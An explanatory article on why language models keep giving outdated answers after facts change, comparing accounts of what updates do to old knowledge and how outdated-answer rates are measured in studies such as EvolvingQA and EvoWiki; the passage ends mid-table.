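# Why language models keep giving outdated answers after a fact has changed, and how the rate is measured

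## Updated facts and three accounts of what happens to the old one

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it picks up most of its facts from the text its developers trained it on. Some of those facts later stop being true. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham took office as prime minister of the United Kingdom, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). As expected, a model whose training text ends in June 2026 will name Keir Starmer as prime minister. It is more surprising when the model still answers "Starmer" after somebody has updated it by changing its weights, training it further or adding a news article to its prompt.

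Commercial assistants make these mistakes. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected answers from four assistants in May and June 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reproduces a reply in which Microsoft's Copilot called Francis the current pope even though it also gave the date of his death, 21 April 2025. The German broadcaster DW reported that ChatGPT, in the same study, named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) had already listed outdated knowledge among the field's open problems.

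Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) do in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In this notation, the old fact is (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer). An update keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, o\*, giving (United Kingdom, prime minister, Andy Burnham). The old answer is the object that was correct before the change, and the new answer is the one correct afterward. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) expresses the same idea as one question with two answers. For "Who is the CEO of Amazon?", the outdated answer is "Jeff Bezos".

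The triple leaves out time. Starmer was prime minister in 2025, and a model that had lost every trace of this would get recent history wrong. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches the date of the change to each pair of answers. Many editing experiments instead use changes that never happened. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit after which the model says Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. Invented changes are practical because the model is very unlikely to have met the new answer in its training text, so any preference for it must come from the update. The drawback is that krypton contradicts the rest of what the model learned about Curie, whereas a real succession comes with a resignation, a date and a record of the predecessor.

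### From prompt to answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose that each surname is a single token and that, after "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", the logit of "Starmer" is 12 and the logit of "Burnham" is 11. The softmax denominator is the same for both names, so "Starmer" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable. The margin is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, here 11 − 12 = −1, and the old answer is more probable when the margin is negative. Real names often run over several tokens, and a model writing freely may name neither man, which complicates any count of outdated answers. In this simple example, adding 1.5 to the logit of "Burnham"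 changes the model's answer without removing anything that favoured "Starmer".

The logits come from a vector. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of layers, and at each token position a transformer keeps a running vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the vector after layer l is

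h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

where a⁽ˡ⁾ comes from attention and m⁽ˡ⁾ from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network. Attention moves information between positions, so that the last word of the prompt can draw on what the model computed at "United Kingdom". An MLP works on one position at a time. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers act rather like a lookup table: a pattern for the subject goes in, remembered properties of the subject come out, and attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

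A last matrix converts the final vector into logits. If we ignore a rescaling step called normalisation, this conversion is linear, so the margin is a sum of contributions from everything the layers added, some favouring the old answer and some the new. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. A strong late contribution can therefore outweigh an earlier one without erasing it.

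Fine-tuning means training a finished model on a further, usually small, set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrices and trains small ones beside them. Where a layer used to compute Wx, it now computes

Wx + BAx

where A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands them again. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with r = 8, this means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was. After training, the developer can fold BA into W and run the model at no extra cost, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. Until then the update sits next to the untouched original, and anyone with the files can switch it off.

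### Ways of delivering the new fact

Weight editing updates a specified fact by changing selected weights directly. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, alters a single MLP matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts at once into several layers.

With fine-tuning, the developer writes examples that state the new fact or answer questions about it, and trains the model on them, with or without LoRA. The developer does not choose which weights store the result.

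Continued pretraining means training a finished model further on newer ordinary text, such as recent news or encyclopedia pages, without marking which facts have changed. *EtCon* (2025) notes that this refreshes a model's knowledge but costs too much to do often at scale, and gives this cost as a reason for weight editing.

The easiest way to update a fact is to put the new information in the prompt. A user pastes in an article, or software fetches a passage from a search engine or memory store and places it before the question. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) calls a version of this in-context knowledge editing. The weights do not change, so whatever the model had stored about Starmer is still there.

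### Replacement, suppression, reweighting, absence

Before an update, the contributions that favour "Starmer" dominate the sum and the margin is well below zero. A successful update can raise the margin above zero in more than one way.

On the replacement account, the contributions for "Starmer" are gone. The weights that used to produce his name now produce Burnham's, and no trace of the old fact can be recovered. ROME's designers aimed to insert the new triple in place of the current one. But Holmov and colleagues object that the claim that an edit overwrites knowledge has rested on the model giving the new answer, which the rival accounts also predict. Replacement is also hard to prove because one method may find a trace that another misses. A model can fail a direct question about a fact and still assign a statement of it a higher probability than it would have if it had never learned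 the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) measures this remaining trace on a scale from 0, the level before the model learned the fact, to 1, the level just after.

On the suppression account, the old fact stays encoded, but something the update added blocks it. Holmov and colleagues propose that with ROME and MEMIT, the edited layer writes an amplified signal into the residual stream, and later attention layers give that signal far too much weight. On their account, this keeps the old fact from reaching the output, although the model could still retrieve it by other routes. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe another way to hide facts. In their model, training on new facts shifts the internal states of all old facts in the same direction, which favours the new answers but keeps the old facts distinct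 from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, further training on them pulls those states back. Their old and new facts concern different people, so it is an open question whether the same would happen when the old and new facts name different holders of the same office.

In the reweighting account, the model encodes both facts, and the update or the prompt shifts the preference between them without a separate mechanism to block the old one. Hossain and colleagues define a strict form of reweighting using a date cue, meaning words that fix the time a question is about, such as "as of August 2026". In this form, the old answer is more probable until the cue is added, which makes the new answer more probable by a wide margin. They tentatively suggest that the model favors the old answer without the cue because it was trained on years of text naming the predecessor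 and only months of text naming the successor.

Any single old answer may also be due to absence, meaning that the model never learned the new fact. The training text may have mentioned Burnham's appointment too rarely, the edit may have failed, or the search may have returned no page about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model does not encode (empty shelves) from facts that it encodes but cannot recall (lost keys). They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model also answers differently worded questions about it, including questions that give the object and ask for the subject. They test only facts that do not change with time. For a changed fact, one has to check separately whether the model encodes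 the old answer and whether it encodes the new one, and absence concerns the new one.

### What each account predicts

The first three columns of the table apply only if the update has made the model give the new answer to at least one form of the question.

| Test | Replacement | Suppression | Reweighting | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old answer return when the prompt changes? | No, apart from guessing or copying | Yes, if the new prompt gets around the block | Yes, if the new prompt favours the old fact | It never left |
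| Does it return when someone removes part of the update? | No; the new answer may vanish, but the old one stays lost | Yes, and a small, well-chosen part is enough | Perhaps, and by degrees | It never left |
| Does it return when training continues on other text? | No, unless that text teaches it again | Yes, if the training disturbs the block | Yes, if the training shifts the preference back | It stays until some text teaches the new fact |
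| Does a date cue bring out the new answer? | The cue is unnecessary | Usually unnecessary; the account makes no special prediction | Yes, even where the plain question fails | No, apart from a lucky guess |

None of these tests is as clean as its row suggests. If the changed prompt contains the word "Starmer", the model may copy it from the prompt, whatever its weights store. News of a succession has the same problem, because articles about Burnham's appointment name the man he replaced. An experimenter can control for this by putting an unrelated politician's name in the same place and checking whether the model outputs that name as often.

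Removal can mislead in a different way. Switching off a LoRA update completely brings back the old answer because it restores the original model, so the result isn't evidence of what the updated model contained. The test is informative when the removed part is small and the rest of the update stays in place. The evidence is stronger if removing the same part also restores facts that were not used to choose it. Otherwise, the selection procedure itself may have supplied the old answer.

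Continued training can make a model lose an edited answer without regaining the old one. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) cautions that the model may settle on a third answer instead. The loss is therefore evidence against replacement only if the model then gives the old answer more often than comparable names.

The date cue separates reweighting from absence well but does little for the other comparisons. A cue that refers to an earlier date is more useful for testing replacement. If the update removed the old fact, a model asked who was prime minister "as of 2025" should do no better than guess, provided that the update's own text did not name the predecessor.

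Suppression and reweighting are the hardest accounts to tell apart, because both leave the old fact in place. Suppose the old fact contributes −3 to the margin and the update contributes +5, so the new answer wins by 2. That margin is consistent with either account. Suppression also claims that the +5 depends on a separable mechanism, and that removing this mechanism would bring back the old answer. If the +5 instead comes from thousands of small changes of about equal weight, removing a tenth of them should leave +4.5, and the new answer would still win by 1.5.

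Mixtures are also possible. An update might partly replace the old fact, weakening it from −3 to −1, and outweigh what remains. Holmov and colleagues also point to work suggesting that transformers retrieve facts through redundant pathways. If so, an edit could replace the old fact in one layer but leave the model with other routes to the old answer.

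## How an outdated-answer rate is counted

An outdated-answer rate is the number of changed facts for which a model gives the old answer, divided by the number of changed facts the researcher chose to count. A model may be counted as giving the old answer if it assigns it a higher probability than the new one, writes it, picks it from a list, or confirms it when asked. The same model can have a different rate under each of these criteria, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which criterion the researcher used and which facts were counted.

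### Four ways to ask

In a forced choice the model writes nothing. The researcher feeds in the question and reads off the probability of each token of the old answer and of the new one. Names differ in length, so Hossain and colleagues average over tokens. For an answer a with |a| tokens and a question q:

s(a, q) = (1/|a|) Σ_t log P(a_t | q, a_1 … a_{t−1})

m = s(new, q) − s(old, q)

R_forced = (number of facts with m < 0) / N

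Here m is the margin and N is the number of changed facts. R_forced is the outdated-preference rate. The efficacy score that Meng and colleagues used for ROME is also based on a forced choice, but it counts the cases where the new answer is more probable than the old one.

Averaging log-probability over tokens can change which answer scores higher. Suppose "Starmer", the old answer, is one token with log-probability −2, while "Burnham", the new answer, splits into three tokens with −2.4, −0.3 and −0.3. "Burnham" totals −3, so the old answer scores higher by 1. Averaged per token, "Burnham" gets −1, and the new answer scores higher by 1. The later tokens of a name are usually easy to predict from the first, so averaging tends to favour names with many tokens. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* uses the margin without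 averaging, and counts a "fallback" when later training brings an updated fact's margin back to zero or below.

For a free answer, the researcher stores both names in advance, lets the model reply in its own words and looks for the names in the reply. If n_old replies contain only the old name and n_new only the new one, two rates are in use:

R_free = n_old / N  or  n_old / (n_old + n_new)

Multiple choice puts the old answer among the options as a distractor:

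R_choice = (number of questions on which the model picks the old answer) / N

A model that guesses among k options picks the old answer 1/k of the time. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's redrawn provinces, uses questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) offered only the old and the new answer, so guessing gives 50%. It reported that its models chose the old answer more than 50% of the time, and only the excess over 50% is evidence of a preference for old facts.

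In a yes-or-no check the researcher proposes an answer ("Is Keir Starmer the prime minister of the United Kingdom?") and the model accepts or rejects it. Each changed fact needs two checks:

A_old = (number of facts whose old answer the model accepts) / N

A_new = (number of facts whose new answer the model accepts) / N

These two need not add up to 1, because nothing stops a model from accepting both names or neither. Some models also lean towards yes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore score acceptance and rejection together. If α is the share of proposals that are false, the score is

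U = (1 − α) · P(yes | true answer) + α · P(no | false answer)

and they subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which is what a model would get by always giving the commoner reply. For changed facts a simpler correction does much the same work: propose names that were never correct as well, and subtract the model's acceptance rate for those from A_old.

### Why the four disagree

Suppose a model is given "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" and assigns a probability of 3% to "Starmer", 2% to "Burnham" and 40% to "the" as the next word. In a forced choice between the two names, this counts as an outdated answer because "Starmer" is more probable. A free answer starts with "the", might continue with "head of the government", and may never include a name.

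Hossain and colleagues found that forced-choice and free answers differed in base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. They took held-out facts on which the old office-holder had won the forced choice and let the models answer freely. Qwen-2.5-7B named the new holder in 21% of its answers and the old one in 10%. The rest named somebody else or gave a definition, such as that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. With a date at the start of the question, the new holder won the forced choice in 61–81% of cases, depending on the model, but was named in only 1–15% of the free answers. They keep the forced choice as their main measure because they want to know which holder the model favours. That seems right for their purpose, but their rates do not predict what a user of these models would read.

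The forced choice has an advantage over free answers because its margin shows how close the model is to changing its answer. If the model always writes its most probable token, margins of −0.1 and −6 can produce the same outdated answer, though only at −0.1 is the model close to switching to the new one.

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more up to date because they show it the current answer, which it might not have come up with on its own. *When Facts Change* (2025), which introduces the evolveQA benchmark, tested 12 models on evolving facts from cloud-service updates and disease-outbreak reports, using several formats that included open-ended and multiple-choice questions. According to Phan and Nguyen's summary, models often picked the current answer from the options but gave an outdated one in their own words. Multiple choice could also make a model look less up to date,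 since the options include the outdated answer too, and a model may favour an option for its position in the list.

Yes-or-no checks and free answers give different results even where no fact has changed. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, accepted the right score in 80% of checks and rejected an altered one in 88%. If the two checks are independent, the model gets both right for about 70% of games (0.80 × 0.88) and accepts both scores for about 10% (0.80 × 0.12). When they trained smaller models on invented facts and then on changed versions of them, the models gave the new version in free answers but confirmed both the old and the new versions in yes-or-no checks. An R_free close to zero and a high A_old can therefore both be correct for the same model.

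### What a free answer can contain

Every free-form answer about a changed fact falls into one of four classes: it names only the new answer, only the old answer, both, or neither.

Some answers contain both the old name and the new one, and these need a separate scoring rule. "Keir Starmer was prime minister until July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded him" is correct, while "The prime minister is Keir Starmer; Andy Burnham is the mayor of Greater Manchester" is out of date. A scorer that looks only for the new name passes both answers, and one that looks only for the old name fails both. Phan and Nguyen classify such answers by which name comes first, which a simple program can do. But both examples name Starmer first, so this rule can't separate them either. When Phan and Nguyen read a sample by hand, they judged that about a third of the answers classified as old-first actually gave the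 new province as their final answer. A better rule is to score the name that the answer presents as current, but this requires a human reader or a second language model.

If the question mentions neither name and an answer in this class gives the succession correctly, the model has evidently learned the new fact, so absence can be ruled out for that fact.

The "neither" category includes refusals, empty replies, definitions and two kinds of wrong name. "Sunak" is an outdated answer, because Rishi Sunak was prime minister before Starmer, but it is older than the one the researcher stored. "Ed Miliband" was never a correct answer, because he has never been prime minister. To tell such cases apart, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, check each answer against a dated list of everyone who has held the post, and separate past holders from names not on the list.

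The distinction matters for choosing between replacement, suppression and reweighting, because the answer "Starmer" is evidence that some of the old fact remains in the model, while "Miliband" is not.

A broken model can also have a low outdated-answer rate. Hossain and colleagues added a fixed vector to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B to push it towards new answers. The share of free answers giving the old holder's name fell from 5% to zero, but so did the share giving the new holder's name, and 72% of the replies were empty. A results table should therefore include all four classes, not just the old-only share.

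### One model, four rates

A hypothetical model is tested on 100 changed facts. Its free answers give only the new name for 60 facts, only the old name for 15, both names for 10 and neither for 15. In a forced choice, it chooses the old name for 30 facts. With a date cue, it can give the new name for 70 facts, including 10 of the 15 for which its free answers gave only the old name.

| What is counted | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
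|---|---|---|---|
| Old-only answers, out of all changed facts | 15 / 100 | 15% | How often does someone asking about a changed fact get the old answer alone? |
| Old-only answers, out of answers naming exactly one of the two | 15 / (60 + 15) | 20% | When the model settles on one of the two names, how often is it the old one? |
| Forced choices for the old answer, out of all changed facts | 30 / 100 | 30% | How often is the old answer the more probable, whether or not the model would write it? |
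| Old-only answers about new facts the model knows, out of all such facts | 10 / 70 | 14% | How often does the model give the old answer although it knows the new one? |

The highest figure is about twice the lowest, and all four describe the same model on the same day.

The gap between 15% and 30% comes from the 25 facts whose free answers were classed as "both" or "neither". Under forced choice, each of these must be counted as either old or new. If the forced choices match the free answers on the other 75 facts, then 15 of the 25 were counted as old.

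The 14% figure excludes apparent absence from both the numerator and the denominator. Five of the 15 old answers concern facts the model showed no sign of having learned, so they look like absence and are left out, which leaves 10 out of 70. Dividing all 15 by 70 would give 21%, a meaningless rate because the five answers concern facts outside the 70.

The rule for "both" matters as well. Counting all ten of those answers as outdated would raise the first rate from 15% to 25%.

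The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between update methods. Suppose a second method leaves the model with 30 new-only answers, 10 old-only and 60 that name neither. Its rate is lower than the first method's out of all changed facts (10% against 15%), but higher among answers that name exactly one of the two (10 out of 40, or 25%, against 20%). If a paper reported only the first rate, the second method would look better, although it left the model unable to answer most of the questions.

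Small samples add further uncertainty. With 15 old answers out of 100 independent facts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%. The interval should be wider if some of the facts changed together, because those facts are not independent. Phan and Nguyen tested 80 wards (the smallest administrative units) from only 24 former provinces, and calculate that even zero old answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

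### Names, aliases and string matching

A program sorts most free-form answers, and it can only compare strings. Kim and colleagues put everything in lower case, strip the punctuation and look for an exact match. Under this rule, "Burnham" doesn't match a stored "Andy Burnham", so a correct answer is counted as "neither".

They also report F1, a softer score that gives credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the stored answer and R the share of the stored answer's words that the model produced, then

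F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Outdated F1 is particularly unreliable for successions, because the old and new answers can share words. Bashar al-Assad followed his father Hafez al-Assad as president of Syria. A model that correctly answers "Bashar al-Assad" shares one word out of two with the old answer, so P and R are both one half and the outdated F1 is 0.5. An outdated F1 well above zero therefore doesn't show that the model ever gave an old answer.

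Lists of aliases fix many missed matches, but an uneven list biases the rate. Someone who has been in office for ten years probably has more recorded spellings and nicknames than someone who arrived last month. If the program misses the new name in an answer that contains both, it counts that answer as old-only. In the worked example, missing the new name in five of the ten answers that contain both would raise the rate from 15% to 20%, even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

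Programming errors can distort the count more than any of this. Hossain and colleagues found that an early version of their code had left every free answer from Mistral-7B empty, because each began with a line break. Phan and Nguyen added a rule for reading an answer given alone on the last line, and it changed 610 labels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 15 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A second language model can also grade the answers, as Davidson and colleagues have it do. The grader needs the stored answers, since its own information about who holds an office may be out of date. Somebody should check the grading by hand, whichever method is used. Phan and Nguyen each labelled 200 answers without seeing the program's labels, and agreed with it on 93% and 92% of them.

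### Controls

A rate of 15% after an update is hard to interpret without the rate before it. The update had a large effect if the model previously gave the old answer to 90% of the questions, but almost none if it did so for 16%. Kim and colleagues therefore report the starting model's scores next to those of each updated model.

Questions about facts that did not change show whether the update damaged the model's other answers. Without them, a model that had learned to answer every question with a newcomer's name would score very well. Kim and colleagues draw their unchanged questions from Wikipedia passages that stayed the same for six months. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar's *When Facts Change* (not the evolveQA paper of the same title) also tests stable facts beside changed ones. Phan and Nguyen compare places that a reform changed with places it did not. This is a closer comparison, because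 the questions look alike and differ only in whether the answer changed.

The researcher must also check separately that the model knew the old fact and that it can produce the new one. To test for the old fact, the researcher can query the earlier version of the model or ask about an earlier date.

The rate depends on how strict the second check is. Hossain and colleagues keep a fact only if, with a date cue, the model gives the new answer an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, which is a probability of roughly 5% per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the old answer won without the cue and lost with it on 10.3% of the facts kept. That share was 13.9% with a stricter threshold of −2. It was 8.7% with a looser threshold of −4, which let in many more facts, few of which showed the conflict.

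Phan and Nguyen check whole models instead of single facts. They ask about the test wards in questions that name the reform, and count a model as knowing the reform if it gives only the new province for at least half of the wards. This is simpler, but a model can pass and still not know many of the individual facts.

Asking about each fact in several wordings keeps the result from depending on just one. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 facts in four wordings each, and 15% of the 400 answers are old. The model could be giving the old answer to every wording for 15 facts, or to one wording in four for 60 facts. The average is the same, but in the second case the model avoids the old answer in three of the four wordings, which would be odd if it had never learned the new facts. Reporting the share of facts for which at least one wording produces the old answer, alongside the average, helps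 to distinguish the two cases. Results can also depend on the wording of the training text. Davidson and colleagues train on ten differently worded statements of each fact and keep the test questions out of the training data, so a model can't succeed by repeating a question it has memorised.

The rate can also change when a test is repeated with the same wording. Phan and Nguyen asked four models the same 80 questions three times, and the overall rates varied by up to 10 percentage points.

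Finally, whether an answer is outdated depends on the date it is judged against, so the researcher has to state that date. Elbadry and colleagues use a copy of the Wikidata database from 27 April 2026. The questions in ViAdminShift refer to 1 July 2025, and because some places changed their official type in 2026, four of the stored answers are correct only for the earlier date. The model may also have access to a date that the researcher did not supply. Phan and Nguyen reached GPT-5.5 through a reseller and did not give it the current date, but it gave the correct date in all seven of their probes, so their "undated" questions were in effect dated.

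## Continued pretraining on monthly Wikipedia changes

Wikipedia releases a full copy of its text every month, so researchers can compare two copies and train a model on the difference. *TemporalWiki* (2022) introduced a benchmark built this way and measured how well models predicted proper nouns in changed and unchanged text. This measure would miss a model that gets better at predicting changed text but still gives the old answer to a question. In 2023, Kim and colleagues built EvolvingQA, which stores the outdated answer to each question beside the updated one and scores both. The models they tested had learned very few of the new facts, which explains most of the results better than the idea that old facts resist updating.

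### How EvolvingQA works

Kim and colleagues used Wikipedia snapshots from February to August 2023. For each month from March on, they kept articles whose changed part was longer than 500 characters, which left 61,000 to 68,000 articles a month. They used the changed parts as training text.

The researchers created the test questions by giving GPT-3.5 the old and new versions of an edited passage. GPT-3.5 decided whether a fact had changed and, if so, wrote one question with two answers. In the prompt's example, Alaska would be the 16th largest country in the world according to the February text and the 17th largest according to the March text. GPT-3.5 also removed pairs of answers that meant the same thing, such as "28" and "Twenty-Eight", and answers that the passage did not support. This produced 7,293 questions about edited facts for March. Another 29,680 questions for that month concern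 new facts, which contradict nothing in the earlier text, and 49,504 concern facts that stayed the same throughout.

Alaska's area did not decrease in March 2023, so this edit was presumably a correction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many Wikipedia edits add to or correct existing information rather than report recent events. When a question is based on a correction, the "outdated" answer was never right, and a model may have learned the "updated" one from another source long before the edit.

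The model was T5-large, a 737-million-parameter transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Kim and colleagues first trained it on the whole February snapshot. They then trained it on the March changes, tested it, trained it on the April changes, and so on until August. During this training, the model had to fill in masked names and dates in passages. Before each test, they fine-tuned the model on 80,000 question-and-answer pairs about unchanged facts so that it would reply with a short answer.

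The study compared several ways of updating the model. Full training changed every weight. K-Adapter added small extra networks to the model, and the LoRA version added low-rank matrices to its attention layers. Both of these versions froze only the encoder and kept training the decoder, so the LoRA run changed some of the original weights, which LoRA normally leaves untouched. The study also tested retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and a fine-tuned T5-large reads them before answering.

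### The March scores

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model's answer exactly matched the stored answer. The last column gives the result when the model had to choose between the outdated and updated answers.

| March 2023 | Unchanged facts | New facts | Edited facts, outdated answer | Edited facts, updated answer | Outdated answer chosen from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
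| Before any update | 5.17 | 4.82 | 2.30 | 2.41 | 53.33 |
| Full training | 3.78 | 5.23 | 2.43 | 2.23 | 52.21 |
| K-Adapter | 4.64 | 5.52 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 52.08 |
| LoRA | 4.65 | 5.57 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 52.07 |
| Retrieval | 40.58 | 18.54 | 4.23 | 23.87 | not reported |

Kim and colleagues argue that a model with perfectly updated knowledge would score close to zero on outdated answers. After full training, the model gave the outdated answer slightly more often than the updated one, and with LoRA the two scores were equal. When required to choose between the two answers, every version chose the outdated one more than half the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models failed both to forget outdated facts and to learn updated ones.

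The retrieval result shows that the questions are usable. When given the right passage, a T5-large model gave the updated answer more than five times as often as the outdated one. However, Kim and colleagues point out that the passages were easy for a search program to find because the questions often repeat their wording.

These scores also show that the choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of full training and retrieval. Out of all edited facts, the outdated-answer rate is 2.4% for full training and 4.2% for retrieval. Out of only the answers that match one of the two stored answers, it is 52% for full training and 15% for retrieval.

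### Did the old facts resist?

The first row of the table weakens the case for resistance. Before seeing any of the updates, the model already gave the outdated answer to 2.30% of the 7,293 edited questions (about 168) and the updated answer to 2.41% (about 176). After full training on the March changes, it gave about 177 outdated answers and 163 updated ones. A count of this size has a standard error of about 13, and Kim and colleagues report a single training run, so full training had no detectable effect on either number.

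A model can give some updated answers even before the update. Kim and colleagues found that some questions contain their own answer. For example, one asks for the name of the railway station in Niimi, which is Niimi station. Others can be guessed from older knowledge. T5's original training text also included sources other than Wikipedia. A model that has learned nothing from the new text would therefore score roughly 2.4% on the benchmark.

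The new facts serve as a control because no old answer competes with them. If old answers were blocking the updates, the model should have learned new facts much more readily than edited ones, but it hardly learned either. Full training raised the March score on new facts from 4.82% to 5.23%, and LoRA raised it to 5.57%. Interference from old answers is therefore not needed to explain the model's failure on edited facts.

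The model trained with LoRA scored 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than the starting model on updated answers in all six months, and its F1 score was also higher every month. But its outdated score was higher in four of the six months. The training seems to have taught the model a few updated answers without making outdated ones less common.

The forced choice is less affected by the low scores. Here too, the starting model preferred outdated answers most strongly, choosing them on 53.33% of the questions. This is very low for a model that had trained on the February text and had not yet seen the March text, because a model that knew all the old facts should have chosen the old answer nearly every time. A model that knew the old answer to a share k of the questions and guessed on the rest would choose it on k + (1 − k)/2 of them, so 53.33% corresponds to a k of about 7%. After full training,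 the same calculation gives about 4%. The starting model therefore had little old knowledge to replace, and the training shifted its choices slightly towards the new answers.

Even the small excess over 50% may not show a preference for outdated answers. Kim and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, which favours shorter answers. If the outdated answers were shorter on average, this alone could have pushed the figure above 50%.

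A fall in outdated answers can be just as misleading if the model has become worse at answering questions in general, as it had by August under full training. The outdated score was 2.10%, compared with 2.65% for the starting model on the same questions. But the updated score was also lower (2.05% against 2.33%), and the score on unchanged facts had dropped from 5.17% to 3.11%.

Kim and colleagues also put "As of May 2023," in front of the questions for the model trained up to May, and its scores fell sharply. When a question asked for a date, the model tended to repeat the one in the cue. The cue should have helped if the model had encoded the updated answers but defaulted to the old ones. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on questions without such cues, so the unfamiliar format may have caused some of the drop.

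### The small-gradient explanation

To explain why the updates failed, Kim and colleagues looked at the gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how much the error on a piece of text would change if that weight changed slightly. Training moves the weights against the gradient. Its overall size, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries:

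‖G‖ = √(Σ_k g_k²)

They computed this norm for samples from the March text, using the starting model. Samples with edited facts often had gradients close to zero, much smaller than those for samples with new facts. They found the same pattern in the April text, using the model already trained on the March text. They suggest that updated text is so similar to what the model learned before that training on it changes the weights very little.

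Passages containing an edited fact produced smaller gradients in this model than passages containing a new one. This doesn't show that the smaller gradients caused the model's failure to learn the updates, because Kim and colleagues did not increase them and check whether the model then learned the updates. The model also scored low on new facts despite their larger gradients, which is evidence against gradient size as the main cause.

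There is also a problem with the idea that a firmly stored old fact produces a small gradient. For a single masked word, the training error is L = −log P(correct word), and its derivative with respect to the logit of word i is

∂L/∂z_i = P(i) − 1 if i is the correct word, and P(i) otherwise.

Suppose the model gives "Starmer" a probability of 0.90 and "Burnham" 0.05, and the new text has "Burnham". The derivatives of the loss with respect to their logits are +0.90 and −0.95, close to the limits of +1 and −1. If the model already gave "Burnham" 0.95, its derivative would be only −0.05. The weight gradients also depend on the layers between the weights and the logits, but a confident wrong prediction should usually produce a large gradient at the word that changed.

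The gradient norms are probably near zero because the model can already predict most of each edited passage. One of the March samples has 29 masked names and dates. If only one of them had changed and the model could predict the other 28, the average error would be about 1/29 of the error on the changed one. Text about a new subject contains many names that the model can't predict, so its average error stays high. If this explanation is right, training on edited passages could still be inefficient, but the near-zero norms would not mean that the old fact itself is hard to change.

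Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024), in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, measured the gradient on the relevant words alone in GPT-2 models with 110 million and 770 million parameters. One of their test sets has sentences whose endings change over time, such as "Joe Biden holds the position of", which ends in "President-elect" in 2020 and "President" in 2021. The average gradient per token on the changing words, and on phrases about new subjects, was 4 to 15 times as large as on ordinary text. They did not compare edited passages with new ones, so this result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' measurement. But it supports the view that the signal at a changed word is strong and that the surrounding text dilutes it.

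Fernandez and colleagues also tested an intervention, which the earlier study had not done. They trained only the layers with relatively large gradients on changing words and froze the others. They scored the result by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the correct words more probable. In the smaller model, ordinary continued pretraining on a year of Wikipedia edits raised perplexity on the 2020 endings slightly, from 80.51 to 83.39, while training only the selected layers lowered it to 74.55. In the larger model, the method made little difference, lowering perplexity from 56.72 to 55.19. The choice of layers to train therefore seems to matter, at least in small models. They did not measure the probability of the old endings, so it is unknown whether the new endings became more probable than the old ones.

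### EvoWiki: larger models that knew more of the old facts

A better test needs models that already know a reasonable number of the old facts. In *EvoWiki*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each about ten times the size of T5-large. They compared snapshots of Wikipedia and the Wikidata database from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and sorted facts into stable, evolved (changed) and uncharted (new) ones. Some of the 3,491 questions about evolved facts need several steps of reasoning, but they separate old from latest answers only for the single-step questions. They trained the models on about 15,000 current Wikipedia articles, on question-and-answer pairs drawn from such text, or on both.

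Tang and colleagues report the share of answers that match the latest fact and the share that match either the latest fact or an outdated one. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share that match only an outdated fact.

| Model, without access to articles | Latest answer (%) | Outdated answer only (%) | Outdated share of all matched answers |
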